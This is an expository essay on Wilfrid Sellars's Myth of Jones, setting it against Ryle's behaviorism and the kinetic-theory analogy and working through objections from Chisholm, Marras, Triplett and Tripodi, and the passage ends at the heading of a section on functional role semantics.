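# Sellars's Myth of Jones and the Case That Mental Concepts Are Theoretical Posits

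## The problem of inner episodes before Sellars

The Myth of Jones is a fable about how people could have come to think of one another as having thoughts. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars imagined ancestors who could talk only about public things. One of them, Jones, invented the idea of inner thoughts to explain what his neighbors did, much as a physicist posits molecules to explain gases. Later philosophers, most famously Paul Churchland, drew the stronger conclusion that everyday talk of beliefs and desires is an empirical theory and might be false. Both ideas grew out of an older problem about what thoughts are and how anyone knows of them.

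Suppose a woman took an umbrella because she thought it would rain. Others could see her take the umbrella, but they could not see the thought that explains why she took it. The thought would explain this even if it turned out to be false. The word "thought" can mean two things here. It may have occurred to her at ten past eight that it was going to rain. Such an event, which happens at a particular time and need not show in behavior, is an inner episode. Or she may have believed all morning that it would rain, even while her mind was on other matters. That belief is a propositional attitude, a state such as believing, desiring or fearing that something is the case. People can take different attitudes to the same proposition, so she may believe it will rain while a gardener hopes it will. Philosophers disagree about what these states are, and some doubt that there are any, but according to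 the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* they widely accept that such states are central to how people explain and predict one another. That everyday practice, with the generalizations it relies on, is called folk psychology.

### The Cartesian answer

René Descartes held in the seventeenth century that the mind is better known than the body. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* presents his view, nothing in a mind is hidden from its owner. Someone looking at a tomato may doubt that it is there, but she cannot doubt that she is sensing what seems to be a tomato or thinking that there is one in front of her. Descartes also held that thinking belongs to a substance distinct from matter, but his claim about knowledge does not depend on that. The claim is also partly right. The woman with the umbrella knows that she expects rain without having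 to infer it from watching her own hand go to the stand, and any rival account has to accommodate this.

The Cartesian view makes it hard to explain how we know other people's minds. In *The Concept of Mind*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) called this view "the official doctrine" and drew out its implications. On this doctrine, each person lives through two histories, a public one of what happens to the body and a private one of what happens in the mind. An onlooker sees only the public history and has to guess at the private one by analogy with his own case: I usually reach for an umbrella because I expect rain, so presumably she does too. He can never check these guesses, because only she has access to her private history.

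Ryle's objection went further than the old worry about whether other minds exist. He argued that if words like "careful", "vain" and "witty" stood for events that only one person could ever inspect, nobody could use them regularly or effectively of anyone else. Yet teachers, magistrates and novelists apply these words to other people every day, mostly correctly, and know how to correct their mistakes.

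A related difficulty is explaining how anyone learns words for inner episodes. A child can learn "cow" because an adult can point at a cow that they both see. An adult cannot point to the child's thought, and the child cannot see the adult's. If "thought" got its meaning from a private sample, neither could tell whether the other had attached the word to the right thing.

### Ryle's answer

Ryle believed that the official doctrine rests on a category mistake, the error of treating a thing of one logical type as if it belonged to another. In his example, a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and playing fields, and then asks where the University is. The University is the way everything he has already seen is organized, not a further building. Ryle thought that someone who looks for minds behind what people do and are apt to do makes the same mistake.

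Ryle replaced hidden events with dispositions. To ascribe a disposition to something is to state what it would do under certain conditions. His example was a brittle pane of glass. One can explain why the glass broke by saying that a stone hit it, which names an event and a cause, or by saying that it was brittle. The second explanation is a general statement that the glass would shatter, rather than stretch or dissolve, if sharply struck. It does not report another event inside the glass. Ryle argued that motives explain actions in this second way. A vain man boasts to a stranger because he is the kind of man who does that, and he need not feel a pang of vanity first. Ryle observed that if there were such a pang, the vain man would be the first to find out how vain he is, but he is usually the last.

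Belief shows itself in a great many ways, whereas brittleness shows itself in more or less one. Someone who believes that the ice is thin skates warily, shudders, warns other skaters, agrees when they call it thin and draws conclusions from its being thin. On this view, the woman's belief about the rain is her readiness to take an umbrella, bring in the washing, tell people to expect a shower, and do indefinitely many other such things. Other people can find out that she has this belief much as they find out that glass is brittle. Ryle thought that she discovers her own long-term motives in the same way that others do, with more evidence but less impartiality.

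Ryle knew that not all talk of minds concerns standing tendencies. A man can be whistling with concentration right now. Ryle compared saying this to saying that a bird is migrating. The bird need only be flying south, but the word "migrating" also lets us predict where it will go next. He called such statements "mongrel categorical", meaning that they are part report and part hypothetical. On this account, concentrating is not a second process alongside the whistling.

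According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, readers thought the book had finished off Cartesian dualism and offered philosophical behaviorism as its replacement. This is the thesis that one can analyze statements about minds into statements about behavior and dispositions to behave.

The analysis becomes circular when written out. Suppose the woman believes it will rain if and only if she would say so when asked. She may want to keep the forecast to herself, so the definition has to add that she wants to tell the truth. Defining the belief by whether she would take an umbrella has the same problem, since she would take it provided that she wanted to stay dry and thought it would keep her dry. Each repair adds another mental word, and a behavioral definition of that word will need belief again. Ryle's own account of vanity is circular in this way. He says that the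 vain man, given a chance of being admired and envied, does "whatever he thinks will produce this admiration and envy". No list of movements could replace "thinks", since what the man does depends on what he supposes will impress people. Sellars made the same point about intelligent behavior in general. When asked what makes nonhabitual behavior intelligent, people find that they have to mention thinking, so an account of thinking as intelligent behavior is "covertly circular".

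This defeats the program of translating mental words into words for bodily movements, but it is less clear how badly it damages Ryle's own position. Ryle described his aim as correcting the "logical geography" of what people already know about minds, and he included daydreams, feelings and things people tell themselves in his lists of what a vain man or a worried skater does. That aim allows him to explain mental concepts by their relations to one another, but such an account cannot explain how a speaker with no mental words could acquire the first of them.

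Sellars remarked that even if candid speech counted as thinking, there would not be nearly enough of it to cover all the occasions when we would say a person was thinking. At ten past eight, for example, the woman stands at the window and says nothing, but it occurs to her that it will rain. Her readiness to take the umbrella may date from that moment, but the thought itself looks like an event.

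### Why looking inward does not help

Sellars wanted to keep inner episodes and their owner's special (though fallible) access to them. He could not simply go back to Descartes, because he rejected what he called "the given", the long-held philosophical assumption that merely having a sensation of red is enough for knowing that one has it, with no learning required. He allowed that a baby may have the sensation. But knowing that something is red means classifying it, which requires the concept of red, and people acquire that concept through long training in public with public objects. It follows that nobody gets the concept of a kind of thing by first noticing things of that kind, since noticing them as such already requires the concept. The argument relies on Sellars's strong premise that all awareness of kinds and facts depends on language, which anyone who thinks that infants or animals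 notice kinds of things will resist. But if he was right, the woman cannot have learned what a thought is by looking within and finding some.

For Sellars, the remaining problem was how an episode can be private, in that each person has privileged access to his own, and still be something others can know about. His example was a sentence about a toothache, which anyone can use to state a fact about the sufferer but only the sufferer can use to make a report. Ryle had dismissed the idea of inner episodes distinct from behavior as a category mistake. Other philosophers accepted such episodes but denied that a shared language could describe them. Sellars thought both views were wrong and drew his solution from the philosophy of science.

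### Theoretical posits and explanation by laws

A theoretical posit is an entity or state that people suppose exists because it would explain what they observe, but do not define in terms of those observations. Molecules are the standard example. For a fixed amount of gas, pressure times volume, divided by absolute temperature, stays very nearly constant. This is the Boyle–Charles law, and people can measure each of its quantities with instruments. In the kinetic theory of gases, physicists also suppose that a gas consists of many tiny molecules in motion.

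The law then follows in a few steps. Let N molecules of mass m fly about in a cubic box with sides of length L. A molecule that moves toward one wall at speed u bounces off, returns after a time 2L/u and gives the wall a push of 2mu at each visit, which comes to an average force of mu²/L. Add up the forces from all the molecules, divide by the area of the wall, and allow for the fact that the molecules move equally in three directions. The result is

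PV = ⅔ × N × (average kinetic energy of a molecule),

where P is the pressure and V the volume. Temperature does not appear in this equation. The theory brings it in with one further claim, that absolute temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the molecules, and from there the Boyle–Charles law is immediate. Sellars compared links of this kind, between what the theory describes and what people can measure, to temporary bridges, which stand until further notice.

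Many philosophers of science at the time thought that explaining something meant deriving it. On this view, we explain an event by deriving a description of it from a law and the circumstances. For example, a sealed can bursts on a fire because the pressure of a gas at fixed volume rises with its temperature, and this can was sealed and got hot. We explain the law, in turn, by deriving it from a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* recounts an awkward consequence that Carl Hempel saw in this view. If the laws explain the events, and the theory only implies the laws, then the theory is a convenience that science could in principle do without.

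Sellars did not accept this layered picture. He thought the kinetic theory explains why gases obey the Boyle–Charles law, to the extent that they do, by identifying a gas with a cloud of molecules. The theory also explains why real gases depart from the law at high pressure, which could not be predicted from the law itself. The departures occur because molecules take up room and attract one another.

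The gas example also bears on Ryle's case against hidden processes. Ryle likened a law to an "inference-ticket", a license to pass from one statement of fact to another. He complained that people who postulate unseen processes behind a disposition gain nothing, since those processes only entitle them to predictions they were already making. This is true of a supposed act of brittleness inside the glass, but not of molecules. For Sellars, it would be a category mistake to think of a piece of wood's inflammability as a hidden burning that becomes visible when the wood catches fire, but it is no mistake to say that the still air in a room contains molecules in violent motion.

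The woman's thought about the rain might then be like the molecules, something others posit to explain what she does. Sellars wrote that the distinction between theory and observation is "involved in" the logic of concepts of inner episodes, but that it would be incorrect to call these concepts theoretical outright.

### Analytic and empirical statements

To work the way the explanation of the bursting can does, the umbrella explanation needs a generalization that connects thoughts with actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) gives an example in which John predicts that Betty will stop at a red light. He infers this from her belief that stopping is safest, her desire to be safe, and the generalization that, other things being equal (a ceteris paribus clause), people act to realize their desires in light of their beliefs. John could also have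 made the prediction without any psychology, from the fact that most drivers stop at red lights, and the philosopher Daniel Hutto suspects that this is how people usually do it.

It matters a good deal whether the psychological generalization is analytic or empirical. An analytic statement is true because of what its words mean, so anyone who denies it misunderstands it. "A widow has had a spouse" is analytic, and no survey of widows could confirm or refute it. The truth of an empirical statement, such as the Boyle–Charles law, depends on how the world is, and observation can count against it.

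According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sellars thought that the usual contrast between analytic and empirical conflates two distinctions. One is between truths of logic and matters of fact. The other is between claims that people can give up only by changing their concepts and claims that observation can overturn without such a change. A basic principle of physics may be a matter of fact, adopted because the whole theory explains so much, and still be impossible to give up without changing what the theory's words mean.

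It is unclear whether any observation could refute the principle that people act on their desires in light of their beliefs. A woman might expect rain, say she wants to stay dry, have an umbrella at hand and still walk out without it, and she might behave like this in everything she does. We could count her as an exception to the principle, or we could equally conclude that she never wanted to stay dry. If the second response is always correct, no observation could refute the principle, and folk psychology, the everyday talk of beliefs and desires that rests on it, is safe from at least that kind of refutation. If the first is sometimes correct, folk psychology can be tested in the same way as the kinetic theory of gases.

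## Sellars's fable of Jones, step by step

If people could have posited thoughts as physicists posited molecules, observation might count for or against claims about thoughts too. In sections 48 to 62 of his 1956 essay, Sellars described how they could have done so, in a story he called "anthropological science fiction".

### What the ancestors can say

The story begins with imagined ancestors who already speak what Sellars calls a Rylean language. He does not explain how they learned to talk, because he thought the puzzle was how anyone learns to speak of inner episodes. The language's basic descriptive words cover the public properties of public objects, which exist in space and last through time. The ancestors can say that the river is wide or that a neighbor is running, but they have no words for thoughts, feelings or sensations.

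They can still say a great deal. They have "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some", and their terms have unclear boundaries, as ours do. They can also describe dispositions using subjunctive conditionals, which say what would happen if something else did, such as "that branch would break if you stood on it". An ancestor can say that his brother would run if a bear came, and would climb a tree if the bear ran after him. He can say whatever Ryle's account of the mind allows him to say about his brother, as long as the account uses no mental words. Sellars doubted that many philosophers still thought such a language could express everything we say about thoughts and experiences.

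Sellars therefore asked what the ancestors would have to add to their language before they could recognize one another as beings that think, observe and have sensations, and why it would be reasonable for them to add it. The first addition is semantic talk, or talk about what words mean and whether sentences are true. Until then the ancestors can treat an utterance only as a cause, an effect or a sign. A shout of "Bear!" makes people run and is a fairly good sign of a bear. With semantic talk they can also say that the shout means there is a bear nearby and, if there is no bear, that it is false.

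Sellars denied that statements about what words mean are shorthand for statements about causes and effects. His example was "'Es regnet' means it is raining". Someone who says this implies that Germans utter "Es regnet" in much the same circumstances as English speakers utter "It is raining", and with much the same results. But he has not said so, and a list of causes and effects would not translate what he did say. The logician Rudolf Carnap thought semantic vocabulary could be built out of formal logic, in which case the ancestors would have had it all along. Sellars disagreed, but he did not think the fable depended on who was right.

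Semantic talk brings the ancestors close to talking about thoughts, since thoughts are also about things and can also be true or false. Sellars considered a "modified Rylean account," on which a thought is just a readiness to say and do certain things, and is about whatever the words would be about. He went further because he wanted thoughts to be episodes that really occur.

The ancestors next learn to make crude, vague theories to explain why things that look alike behave differently, or why things that look different behave alike. For example, an ancestor might find that only one of two mushrooms with the same shape and color is deadly, and suppose that it contains something nobody can see. Sellars found this plausible because he thought that scientists refine a way of explaining things that ordinary people have always used. Ordinary people generalize from "every A so far has been B" to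 "every A is B", but they also guess at hidden things that would account for what they see.

Such guesses usually rely on a model. According to Sellars, scientists usually begin by describing familiar objects behaving in familiar ways, rather than with abstract postulates that they then connect to observations. They can then see how the puzzling events would arise if they consisted of that sort of thing. They also add a commentary that limits the analogy, although "not precisely nor in all respects". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of protons modeled on billiard balls, where the protons were taken to be hard and round but not striped.

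### What Jones adds

Jones is a genius who lives among these people. He notices that his neighbors often talk their way through what they are doing, but they also act intelligently when they say nothing. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone changing a kitchen faucet reads parts of the instructions aloud, announces what she will do next, and then falls silent for a while but keeps working just as sensibly. Jones wants to know what is going on in her during the silence.

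Jones proposes that speech is the last stage of a process that begins inside the speaker, with an episode that resembles saying something. This inner episode causes the speaker's intelligent behavior, whether or not the process ends in spoken words. Because Jones models these episodes on speech, he describes them as "inner speech" and calls them thoughts.

Sellars gives the example of a hungry person who says "Here is an edible object" and eats it. Before Jones, an onlooker might have said that the man ate because he had gone without food and had announced that there was some here. According to Jones, given the man's hunger, his inner utterance of the same sentence caused him to eat. It also led to the announcement, which did not itself cause the eating. The announcement and the eating are related like a falling barometer and a storm, which both result from a drop in air pressure. This view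 has an advantage when the man eats without saying anything. If his words had caused him to eat in the first case, the same behavior would need a different cause in the second. Jones can explain the eating in both cases by the inner utterance.

The explanation depends on both the man's hunger and his thought. Someone who had just finished a large meal could have the same thought and leave the food alone. In this example Jones posits something like a belief but takes for granted whatever moves the man to eat. A philosopher who wants to treat desires as posits too has to extend the fable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy does this without comment when it has Jones's pupils learn "believing" and "wishing" along with "thinking".

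Jones explains speech by inner episodes that are themselves modeled on speech. Triplett and deVries, in *Is Sellars's Rylean Hypothesis Plausible?*, argue that this is no more circular than explaining the behavior of billiard balls by tiny particles modeled on billiard balls. Their defense works as long as the particles differ from the balls in some respects, so Jones needs a commentary that states how the inner episodes differ from speech.

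In his commentary, Jones says that inner speech involves no hidden tongue movements and makes no sound. He keeps the idea that episodes of inner speech mean something and are about something, as spoken sentences are. Sellars distinguishes inner speech from the voice that many people seem to hear in their heads when they think. That voice is verbal imagery, and Jones does not yet have the concept of an image. Nor does he suppose that a thought feels like anything to the person who has it.

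Sellars also wanted to distinguish Jones's theory from Descartes's view of the mind. The thoughts Jones posits are inner and unobserved, but Sellars considered them no more suspect than the particles of physics. They are in people as molecular impacts are in a gas, not as a ghost would be in a machine. The theory does not require thinking to belong to a separate substance, although Sellars conceded that early peoples may have had good reason to believe in one. Nor does it require that people choose their words as tools for conveying their thoughts. It even allows that children become able to think by learning to talk, and can think silently only once they talk well.

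### Jones as a behaviorist

Although Jones invents the idea of inner thoughts, Sellars calls him a forerunner of behaviorism because of his method. Methodological behaviorism is a proposal about how to build new concepts, whereas philosophical behaviorism, the view that readers took from Ryle, is a thesis about concepts we already have. A psychologist who adopts the method may admit that people have beliefs and wishes and can often identify them by introspection. But he uses everyday mental words only as a source of ideas, and he constructs his own concepts from scratch to explain the behavior he observes. Jones has to work this way because his language has no mental words.

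Tripodi, in *Revisiting the Myth of Jones*, finds two separate demands in the scientific behaviorism of the period. All of a psychologist's evidence must come from overt behavior, and he must be able to define each of his concepts in terms of that behavior. Jones meets the first demand but ignores the second. His only evidence is what people say and do, but he introduces thoughts as the causes of this behavior instead of defining them as tendencies to behave in certain ways.

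Sellars argued that the demand for definitions was too strict. Physicists do not follow it, and if chemists had defined their concepts by the observable properties of substances, there would be no theory of molecules. Tripodi credits Sellars with helping to bring down scientific behaviorism in the same years that the linguist Noam Chomsky attacked B. F. Skinner's behaviorist account of language. Tripodi also thinks philosophical behaviorism is true of the ancestors at the start of the story, because for them thinking is just behaving or being disposed to behave in certain ways. For Sellars, Ryle's mistake was to think the same is true of us.

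Jones defines thoughts neither by behavior nor by what happens in the brain, and he knows nothing about nerves. Sellars held that a theory can explain behavior before anyone connects it with physiology. He imagined chemists who develop a successful theory before anybody has noticed electricity or magnetism. Later scientists might have good reason to identify some of the chemists' concepts with electromagnetic ones, but the chemists did not mean anything electromagnetic by them, and their explanations were good without the identification. In the same way, thoughts might "turn out" to be complex events in the cerebral cortex. Sellars remarked in 1956 that many people already found this reasonable and supposed that the cortex works somewhat like a calculating machine.

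Sellars thought physiology had some bearing on what "thought" means. In his view, a theoretical term has two roles: to explain the events the theory is about, and to fit eventually into a single picture of the human organism. The less a theorist can guess about that fit, the closer his concept is to what Sellars called a pure theoretical concept. Jones's concept is very pure because he has no idea where thoughts will fit. Sellars insisted that this purity is a matter of method and leaves open whether thoughts are physical.

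### The two disclaimers

Jones teaches his theory to the others. They use it to explain one another's behavior, and then their own, on the same sort of evidence. With some training, they learn to say what they are thinking without first observing their own behavior, and the word "thought" gains what Sellars calls a reporting role.

Because of this reporting role, Sellars would not call our concepts of thinking theoretical. In section 51, before Jones appears, he writes that it would be "paradoxical and, indeed, incorrect, to say that these concepts are theoretical concepts", referring to concepts of inner episodes. In section 59, when Jones's theory is complete, he says it would be "most misleading to say that concepts pertaining to thinking are theoretical concepts", although the contrast between theoretical and nontheoretical language might clarify their status. The earlier remark is stronger,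 since a misleading statement can still be true.

Both disclaimers are about the concept of thought we have now, which we use to explain other people and also to report on ourselves, rather than the one Jones first invented. Sellars says that Jones's concept is theoretical in the straightforward sense that nobody can define it in observational terms. A philosopher who cites the fable to show that beliefs are nothing but posits therefore leaves out its ending. Triplett and deVries similarly think that Paul Churchland and others seriously misread Sellars when they treat him as an eliminativist, someone who expects science to discard thoughts as the posits of a bad theory. In the fable, Jones's theory is sketchy but essentially correct, and thoughts really do cause intelligent behavior.

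### The second act

Jones next posits sense impressions to explain why people sometimes seem to see things that are not there. In an example from Triplett and deVries's commentary on the essay, Fred is plainly frightened and says that pink elephants are dancing in front of him, while Charlie stands beside him and sees none. Jones concludes that Fred is in the state he would normally be in if he were seeing pink elephants. He calls such states impressions and supposes that they result from physical things acting on the eyes and other organs. They need a different model from thoughts because, on the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading of Sellars, sensations have a quality of their own and are not about anything. Jones models them on replicas inside the perceiver. The model for an impression of a red triangle is a red, triangular wafer, but Jones's commentary on the model adds that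 the impression is a state of the person and is neither red nor triangular. Sellars thought the essential likeness was structural, in that impressions resemble and differ from one another in a pattern like that of visible colors and shapes. Jones's pupils eventually learn to report their impressions too.

### What the fable is meant to prove

Tripodi restates the fable as a conditional argument. If people in community A had resources B, learned theory C and went through training D, they would acquire concept E. In the fable, the letters stand for the following:

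- A: the ancestors, who think, act and talk but have no concept of an inner episode
- B: semantic talk and the ability to make theories
- C: Jones's theory that thoughts, modeled on speech, cause intelligent behavior
- D: the training by which people learn to report their own thoughts
- E: the concept of a thought that we actually have

This version shows how much the argument depends on E. It would not be surprising if the ancestors ended up with some concept of a hidden cause of behavior, but Sellars needs them to end up with our concept, including our ability to say immediately what we are thinking. Tripodi believes that the training could not give them this, and that the argument is therefore invalid.

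If the conditional is true, it refutes a claim about what must be the case. *Wilfrid Sellars's “Rylean Myth” or “Myth of Jones” Argument* lays out the reasoning in premises. On the Cartesian view, people can acquire concepts of mental states only by having such states, being directly aware of them and abstracting the concepts from that experience. But there is another coherent account, in which people acquire these concepts by making a theory to explain puzzling behavior. So direct awareness is not the only possible source. The argument needs only one possible case, so it leaves open how people really came to talk about thoughts.

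### Whether there could have been such people

Critics have doubted that even this one case is possible. Ausonio Marras argued that Sellars's description of the ancestors is incoherent. Roderick Chisholm and Timm Triplett objected that it is too implausible to take seriously. Triplett debates the point with Willem deVries, who defends the fable, in the dialogue they wrote together.

Triplett points out that the ancestors are supposed to be just like us except in their concepts, so they feel pain and get hungry. He retells the fable as the discovery of hunger. For generations people notice that those who go without food hunt with unusual vigor, but it never occurs to any of them that they feel hungry. Then a Jones finds that chewing a certain leaf stops people from hunting even when they have not eaten for a long time, and that a certain root sets them hunting straight after a meal. He infers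 that some state inside them must be more directly responsible for the hunting than going without food. Triplett thinks nobody who had ever been hungry could need this inference.

deVries replies that the ancestors would have a concept that does most of the same work, that of food deprivation. With their conditionals they could say that a man acts as if he had been deprived of food although he has just eaten. He adds that people usually attend to the world through their sensations and not to the sensations themselves. A man in a fight attends to his enemy and his wound, and someone learning to paint has to work hard to see how things look. Triplett answers that hunger often comes when there is nothing to attend to or do. Bad weather keeps the hunter at home, and he sits there for hours feeling hungry. Hunger also fades in a long famine while the deprivation continues, so people would have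 had many chances to notice that the two are different. To this deVries can say only that noticing a difference does not force anyone to think of hunger as an inner state, which is true but does not make it likely that nobody ever would.

Thoughts are a harder case for Triplett. He imagines a man who has been rejected by the woman he loves and is too ashamed to tell anyone. The man silently plots and rehearses speeches to her that he never gives. Surely, Triplett thinks, the man knows that something private is going on in him. According to deVries, the man would describe himself as both drawn toward her and held back, and would explain each change of mood by a change in what he was disposed to do. Triplett points out that the man also knows he isn't really speaking to her when he rehearses. If he recognizes the speeches as something like speech that nobody else can hear, he has already had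 Jones's idea. deVries suggests that the man might believe the conversations really take place in another world, as some cultures have believed about dreams.

Triplett says that suggestion is hard to accept for a man who is wide awake and can see his own hut around him. He still calls the argument about thoughts a draw, because he may lack the imagination to see how such people would think. He does not concede the argument about sensations. A thought is about something, so the person who has it could always mistake it for a feature of the world, but hunger is not about anything, so the same explanation does not work for it.

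deVries has a better answer about the lover in his remark that Triplett's examples reveal images and not thoughts. A man could notice the words and pictures running through his head and still not suppose that silent episodes with meaning cause his intelligent behavior, which is what Jones's theory adds. Triplett replies that most people would count the words and pictures as thinking. He also says that an ancestor who recognized them would already have given up behaviorism. If Triplett is right, Jones had less to discover than Sellars supposed, but he would still have had to connect these episodes with what people do.

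The argument may survive even if the ancestors are implausible. Tripodi holds that the fable, as science fiction, needs only to be logically possible. He applies this to a psychological finding that seems to count against it. According to the psychologist Paul Bloom, even a fourteen-month-old who learns a simple word is using a complex set of abilities, which some researchers call a theory of mind. It is therefore doubtful that real people ever mastered a language before they understood minds. Tripodi answers that a child's understanding at that age is tacit, and that the ancestors could have the same tacit understanding but still lack the explicit concept of a thought as an inner episode.

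Other readers think Sellars wanted more than bare possibility. After telling the story, he asks "is my myth really a myth?" and invites the reader to recognize Jones as humanity on its way from the cave to the laboratory. Tripodi reports that deVries and Triplett, in their commentary, take this suggestion seriously and conclude that Sellars failed by his own standard, since the story conflicts with the best theories of how language and human concepts developed. *Wilfrid Sellars's “Rylean Myth” or “Myth of Jones” Argument* takes a middle position, that the story should be coherent and have "some empirical plausibility".

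Sellars's story needs only to be coherent to refute the claim that people could get the concept of a thought only by looking inward. But a philosopher would have to look at how people now use their concepts of belief and desire to show that these work like the concept of a molecule, even if Jones had been a real person.

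## Overt speech as the model for thought

Jones's neighbors can already say what an utterance is about and whether it is true. Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality. Jones models thoughts, the silent episodes he posits, on overt speech and applies the same semantic terms to them. Sellars wrote that describing overt speech is "the primary use" of these terms. His account works only if people can understand what it is for speech to mean something without relying on the idea that it expresses a thought.

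### Meaning as functional classification

Sellars thought that the sentence "'Rot' means red" explains a German word to an English speaker by giving an English word with the same use. It is natural to read the sentence as stating a relation between a word and a color, just as "Cowley adjoins Oxford" states a relation between two places, but Sellars thought this was a mistake. He compared it with "'Und' means and", where "means" has the same sense, but few people would suppose that "und" stands for an object called Conjunction. German speakers use "und" to join sentences and "rot" to report and describe a color.

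When we say what a word means, we classify it by its functional role, which is the pattern of causes, effects and inferences that makes it the kind of word it is. We classify chess pieces in a similar way. A pawn can be made of wood or ivory, but it is a pawn because of how players may move it. Sellars imagined Texans playing chess with cars for pieces and counties for squares.

Sellars later invented a notation, called dot quotes, for classifying expressions by their function. Ordinary quotation marks around "red" pick out an English word with three letters. Dots around it make a general term, •red•, for any expression in any language that has the function "red" has in English. "'Rot' means red" then becomes "'Rot's, in German, are •red•s", which has the same form as "These bits of ivory are pawns".

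The notation also shows how thoughts can have meaning in the same sense as words. The role of "It is raining" does not require sound, just as a pawn does not have to be made of wood. A person who thinks that it is raining has an inner •it is raining•, an episode that does in her roughly what the spoken sentence does among speakers. Jones's commentary keeps this role but removes the sound and the moving tongue from the model.

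### One word in three kinds of move

Sellars described the role of a word by three kinds of move that speakers make with it: from perception to words, from words to other words, and from words to action. Suppose a woman is picking tomatoes. She looks at a ripe one in good light and says "That's red". From this she can infer "That's colored" and "That isn't green", and, given what she knows about tomatoes, "That's ripe". She then says "I'll pick the red one now", and picks it. A German picker makes the same moves with "rot", which is why "rot" is a •red•.

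A parrot trained to squawk "red" at tomatoes doesn't mean red, because it infers nothing from the squawk. The philosopher H. H. Price gave the name "thermometer view" to the idea that "red" gets its meaning from being a predicate people produce in response to red things. Sellars agreed with Price that this view was too simple, and thought that nobody understands "red" without knowing a good deal else.

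The woman with the umbrella can make the same three kinds of move silently. She sees dark clouds and has an inner •it is going to rain•. This leads to an inner •I'll get wet without an umbrella• and then, since she wants to stay dry, to an inner •I'll take the umbrella•, and she reaches for it. On Sellars's account, her first thought is about rain because of its place in this pattern, and she does not need to grasp any further relation between her mind and the rain.

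The pattern is partly a matter of rules. O'Shea (2017), in *‘Psychological Nominalism’ and the Given, from Abstract Entities to Animal Minds*, stresses that "red" gets its meaning from how people ought to use it, so someone who calls a banana red has made an error, not just done something unusual. Sellars still hoped that science could explain how people come to talk this way without itself using any "ought". O'Shea quotes him distinguishing two questions about the role of a word. One is about what the word does as a predicate, and must be answered in semantic terms. The other is about the causes and effects of the sound, and is like asking about the role of hydrochloric acid in the electrolysis of water. Sellars thought the second question could be answered completely in causal terms, although O'Shea doubts that he ever fully worked out how the two answers fit together.

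### Chisholm's objection

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm thought that Sellars had the relation between speech and thought backwards. Chisholm's *Intentionality and the Theory of Signs* (1952) had taken up the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano's claim that intentionality is peculiar to the mental, and he and Sellars debated the matter in letters in 1956 and 1957. Chisholm agreed that both thoughts and sentences are about things, but he believed that sentences get their aboutness from thoughts, which could be about things even if there were no language. Without thoughts, a sentence would be a string of marks or noises. Rosenthal's *Thought, consciousness, and the given* (2025) quotes Chisholm's conclusion that "nothing would be intentional were it not for the fact that thoughts are intentional". Chisholm still held this view in *The Primacy of the Intentional* (1984), where he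 says that the German word "Pferd" refers to horses in so far as people use it to express thoughts about horses.

Chisholm also objected to the fable itself. Suppose an ancestor says that his neighbor's shout means there is a bear nearby. Chisholm thought that with a little reflection the ancestor would see that this implies something about what the neighbor is thinking. If so, the ancestors already had the concept of a thought when they learned semantic talk, so Jones did not need to invent it.

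Sellars agreed with much of this. In his story, thoughts come first and cause speech, and a person who had no thoughts would not be speaking intelligently. But he distinguished the order in which things depend on one another from the order in which people come to understand them. The motion of molecules causes the pressure of a gas, yet physicists understood pressure first and formed the concept of a molecule by analogy with small bodies they could see. Similarly, speech can depend on thought even if people need the concept of meaningful speech to form the concept of a thought.

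This answers the argument from dependence, which Rosenthal also finds in John Searle. Searle held that thoughts can be about things on their own but speech cannot, and that philosophers must therefore analyze the meaning of speech in terms of thought. That conclusion does not follow, because the order of analysis need not match the order of dependence.

Chisholm's point about the ancestors is harder to settle. Rosenthal replies that people who have thoroughly learned Jones's theory would take talk of meaning to imply talk of thoughts because, according to the theory, speech expresses thoughts. The implication would seem obvious to them even if their ancestors had known nothing of it. It would also seem obvious if Chisholm were right, so its obviousness to us supports neither side. Chisholm mostly restated his position in the letters and did not show what was wrong with explaining meaning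 by roles. Sellars showed that the two orders can differ, but he still had to describe the role of speech without relying on the concept of thought.

### Whether the account is circular

In the 1970s Ausonio Marras argued that Sellars's account is circular. Jones models thoughts on intelligent speech, because a parrot squawking "It's raining" would be a poor model for thinking. But it is hard to say what makes speech intelligent without mentioning that the speaker understands his words and is saying what he thinks. If the ancestors need these ideas to tell speech from squawking, they must already have the concept of thought that Jones is supposed to introduce.

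Sellars can reply that the ancestors need only notice what the parrot fails to do, which is a matter of public fact. It squawks "It's raining" but doesn't then take cover or say that the ground will be wet. A similar worry arises about rules, because a child who had to think about the rules for a word before she could follow them would need thoughts in order to learn to speak. Sellars's answer was that the adults know how a child ought to talk and train her until she does, so she conforms to the rules without having to think of them. The adults do have thoughts, but this is not circular, since the fable denies the ancestors only the concept of a thought.

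Lying makes the problem more difficult. A man who says "I'll meet you at the river" with no intention of going uses the sentence with its usual meaning, but doesn't act as people who say it usually do. Jones therefore needs to model thoughts on sincere speech, but "sincere" seems to mean "saying what one thinks", which already relies on the concept of thought. In later work, Sellars took as Jones's model what he called thinking-out-loud, which is candid speech not aimed at an audience, such as talking oneself through a repair. The ancestors could pick out many such cases without the concept of sincerity. They might notice that people's words match their next actions more reliably when nobody else is in sight than when they are talking to a rival. This test would be rough, but Jones needs only enough good examples to begin his theory.

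Thinking-out-loud also counts against the British philosopher Paul Grice's view that what a speaker means depends on what he intends his hearers to believe or do. Someone muttering over a repair means something by her words but has no hearer in mind. If Grice were right, nobody could understand what a speaker means without the concept of an intention, so speech could not serve as the model that first gives people mental concepts.

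Rosenthal also uses insincere speech to argue against Grice. A liar and an honest man may both intend their hearers to believe that a bridge is safe, so Grice has to say that they mean the same thing. Rosenthal thinks the liar has no thought that matches his words and means nothing by them, much like an actor speaking a line. This is hard to accept, since if the bridge gave way, the liar could hardly defend himself by claiming he hadn't meant that it was safe. The muttering repairer is a better case for Sellars, because we can agree that she means something without first accepting a theory of lying.

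### Functional role semantics

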